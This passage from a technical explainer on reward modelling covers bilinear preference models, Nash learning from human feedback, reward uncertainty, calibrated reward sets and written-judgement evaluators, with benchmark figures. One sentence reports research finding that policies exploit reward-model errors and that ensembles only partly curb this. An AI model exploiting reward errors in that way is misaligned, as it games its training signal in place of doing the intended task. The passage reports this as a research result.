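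The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where v = (r(x, y), 1) and λ = 1, for which the formula gives r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough dimensions, the bilinear model can represent any table of log-odds between answers in a finite set. As with one-hot features, this result gives no guarantee about answers outside the table.

An alternative is to feed both answers into one network that predicts the winner. This also allows cyclic preferences, but the prediction can depend on the order of the answers, and comparing every pair among K answers takes about K²/2 runs of the network. The bilinear model takes K runs, plus vector products that take little compute.

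### Measured gains from the bilinear model

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry and bilinear models on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, the bilinear model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These are the best results from four embedding sizes, all of which beat the Bradley–Terry model. With the larger model, most of the gain was in ordinary chat, and accuracy on reasoning fell slightly.

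The ability to represent cycles doesn't explain this gain. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, and a model with one score per answer could get every item right. The extra dimensions may instead make training easier. On four datasets the researchers built from cyclic preferences, the bilinear model scored 100% and the Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%, but those tests don't show how common cycles are.

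The researchers then used each kind of model to train policies and compared their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The bilinear model gave the higher raw win rate in all 12 combinations of model size, training method and round, but it also always led to longer answers, by 65% in one case. After a correction for length, it did better in only 2. This is weak evidence that dropping the single score makes a better policy.

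### Nash learning from human feedback

Without a single score, "maximize the reward" no longer defines a training goal. In 2023 Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. The policy π solves

max over π, min over π′ of E[P(y preferred to y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and y′ from the opponent π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can gain by changing alone. Without the KL terms, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent on average. In rock–paper–scissors, it gives each option a third of the time, whereas a policy that always gives rock loses to one that always gives paper.

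Counterintuitively, an option's share of the equilibrium can fall when people prefer it more strongly. Suppose people choose the winning option in each rock-paper-scissors pairing 70% of the time, and then start choosing rock over scissors 90% of the time. Rock's share falls from a third to a quarter, and paper's rises from a third to a half, although preferences between paper and the other two options haven't changed.

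Nash learning also doesn't fix the problem with anonymous choices. In the example where A has the higher mean utility but people choose it over B only 44.9% of the time, the equilibrium without KL terms always gives B.

Zhang and colleagues train against the bilinear model by scoring each answer by its average s against answers from the current policy, updating the policy towards high-scoring answers, and repeating. This average works like an ordinary reward within a round, but it changes with the policy. They prove that the average of the policies approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, assuming the policy class can represent each update. Wu and colleagues' bound also covers general preferences, so dropping the single score need not worsen the dependence on T.

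### The distance from a single score

How much there is to gain depends on how far preferences are from differences between scores. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures this pair by pair, as the gap between the true log-odds and those of a Bradley–Terry model. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, define one number for a whole set of preferences. If U(y, y′) is the log-odds that people choose y over y′, their measure D is the smallest number for which some scores r satisfy

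|U(y, y′) − (r(y) − r(y′))| ≤ D for every pair.

Their definition allows a different function for each of the two answers, but this makes no difference for log-odds.

| Preferences | Largest log-odds | D |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, with reward gaps up to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| A cycle in which each answer beats the next two thirds of the time | 0.69 | 0.69 |

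If D = 0 and the game uses log-odds instead of win probabilities, Nash learning and standard RLHF give the same policy. The payoff is then r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's answer has no effect on which answer is best.

Koriyama and Liang compare both methods with a third, which repeatedly replaces the current answer y with an answer y′ drawn with probability proportional to π_ref(y′)·exp(U(y′, y)). When D is small, the first step gives almost the same policy as RLHF with a reward equal to each answer's average log-odds against the starting model. The second step adds the main correction for cycles, and later steps add little. Nash learning has the same correction to first order.

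Their analysis uses β = 1. With a smaller β, the log-odds and therefore D are divided by β, so at β = 0.1 the second row's D of 0.14 becomes 1.4. A slight inconsistency in people's choices can therefore matter a good deal under strong optimization. D is also a worst-case measure, so one odd pair among millions can make it large. In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, the average departures from single scores were small, which is a reason to expect only modest gains from dropping single scores there.

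### Uncertainty about the reward

A developer can keep the linear form but replace the single estimate of θ with a distribution. The simplest version starts from a Gaussian prior with variance 1/ρ in every direction. After training, it approximates the distribution of θ by a Gaussian centred on the fitted vector, with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature matrix of the loss from the convexity argument plus ρ times the identity matrix. Suppose there is one feature, ρ = 1, and 100 comparisons between answers that have nearly equal rewards but differ by one unit in that feature. Then H is 26 and the standard deviation of θ is about 0.2. If no comparison covers the feature, the standard deviation stays at its prior value of 1. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds this calculation to a reward head of about 512 parameters after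 ordinary training.

An ensemble method trains several heads or networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores near zero. Without it, two members could agree on every comparison but have scores that differ by a large constant, and that difference would be counted as uncertainty.

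Uncertainty about individual scores can also mislead when only the gap between them matters. If two answers share a feature whose weight is unknown, both scores are uncertain, but the data may still determine the gap. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap, so it would treat the gap as uncertain even when the data determine it.

None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* consistently did best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The study measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but did not train policies with them. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against ensembles and found that ensembles reduce how much policies exploit reward errors but don't eliminate the problem, because the members often make the same mistakes. A distribution over θ has the same weakness. With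 enough data, it would be narrow around the wrong weights for the student who wants a proof or an example.

Other models predict a mean and a variance for each answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this with two output heads. But Fang and colleagues showed that comparisons alone don't determine the scale of the variance.

### Sets of rewards that match disagreement

A set of rewards can also represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives k rewards the weights α₁, …, α_k, which add up to one. For each pair of responses y and y′, the total weight of the rewards that rank y above y′ should match the share of people who prefer y. The set is ε-calibrated if the average squared difference between the total weight and the share is at most ε.

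Three equally weighted linear rewards with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly. They can't reproduce a stronger cycle because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three shares add up to at most two. The bilinear model has no such limit, but it doesn't describe a population in which each person has a consistent ranking.

A small set of rewards is enough. If a developer drew k people at random and used their true rewards, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 rewards has an average squared error of at most 0.01 across pairs. Finding a good set is harder. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds a perfectly calibrated set, even with one prompt and every share known exactly. The data also don't determine the set, as with other anonymous choices.

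Halpern and colleagues therefore add one reward at a time, fitting each to the remaining error, and then readjust the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four rewards matched people's choices on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and improvement slowed after about six rewards. This comparison favours the sets because it treats a single reward as if everyone agreed with its ranking. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a single ranking predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.09 on that pair, but a Bradley–Terry model with a single reward can predict 70% and have no error.

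Each reward in the set produces its own policy, so after training a developer can show users several answers or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Unlike the low-rank rewards for individual people, this method doesn't require knowing who made each choice, but it requires several labels for each pair.

### Judging in words

A language model can also judge answers by writing. It reads the prompt and two answers, writes an assessment J, and then states which answer is better. The probability of a verdict is

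P(verdict | x, y, y′) = Σ P(J | x, y, y′) · P(verdict | x, y, y′, J), summed over possible assessments J.

Such a judge can apply the instruction "a proof or an example, but not both" without any new feature, and it can be used before anyone has collected comparisons. But its verdicts may not form a ranking, and theorems stated in terms of d don't apply to them. Its written reasons also may not show what determined the verdict.

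The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. *CAMEL* (2026) explains that a scalar model scores answers efficiently but gives no reasons, while a judge needs more computation the more tokens it writes. Comparing nine answers in pairs takes 36 judgements, or 18,000 written tokens at 500 tokens each. A scalar model reads each answer once and writes nothing. *CAMEL* reduces the computation by making written reflection depend on the judge's confidence.

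Some judges score each answer separately against written criteria. *CE-RM* (2026) does this with the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, so the scores are comparable. A weighted sum of these scores is again a linear reward, as in the rubric-based training described earlier. It can't represent an interaction between criteria unless one of the criteria describes that interaction.

### Current practice and benchmark results

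According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026), the linear scalar head that Lambert calls the default is still the standard design. Models that predict whether a solution or a single reasoning step is correct often use a similar head, but they learn from correctness labels instead of comparisons.

Judges that write out text are now also common in research. In November, *RightDiff* (2026) compared its method with scalar models, judges that reason in words, and judges that use written criteria. These sources describe published methods and open tools, so they don't show how often companies use each kind internally.

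Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail existing reward models on reward benchmarks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of long answers, found the same in most of its categories. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where most models with a numeric head scored about 70% and generative judges scored over 90%. Working through a solution step by step plausibly helps a judge find errors that a single pass would miss.

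*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model trained on 44,000 items, averaged 76.5% over five benchmarks. Its scores ranged from 61.7% to 93.9%, and on one benchmark it was the best open model tested. A scalar model of modest size is therefore still competitive, but a developer who needs to check reasoning has good reason to use a generative judge despite the extra compute.

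### What each option requires

The last column assumes unlimited comparisons of the kind that the method uses.

| Option | Data | Computation | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear reward | Comparisons roughly in proportion to the number of features | Convex fit, one pass per answer | θ, except in directions that no comparison covers |
| Trained features or nonlinear head | Usually more, with no useful general bound for large networks | Non-convex training, one pass per answer | Reward gaps, but not the features or weights |
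| Kernel or Gaussian process | Grows quickly with the number of inputs | Convex fit, but about a billion matrix entries for 33,000 comparisons | Reward gaps near the data |
| Bilinear preference model | Comparisons that link the same answers in different pairs | One pass per answer, and repeated rounds to train the policy | Choice probabilities, but not the vectors, since rotating them all together changes nothing |
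| Distribution over θ or ensemble | The same comparisons as for one reward | One large matrix or several heads or networks | The same as for one reward; elsewhere the spread depends on the prior or the random start |
| Calibrated set of rewards | Several labels per pair | Several reward models and policies | The share of people who prefer each answer, but not the individual rewards |
| Judge that writes | None to start, or comparisons for further training | Often hundreds of tokens per judgement | Verdict probabilities, but not the reasons behind them |
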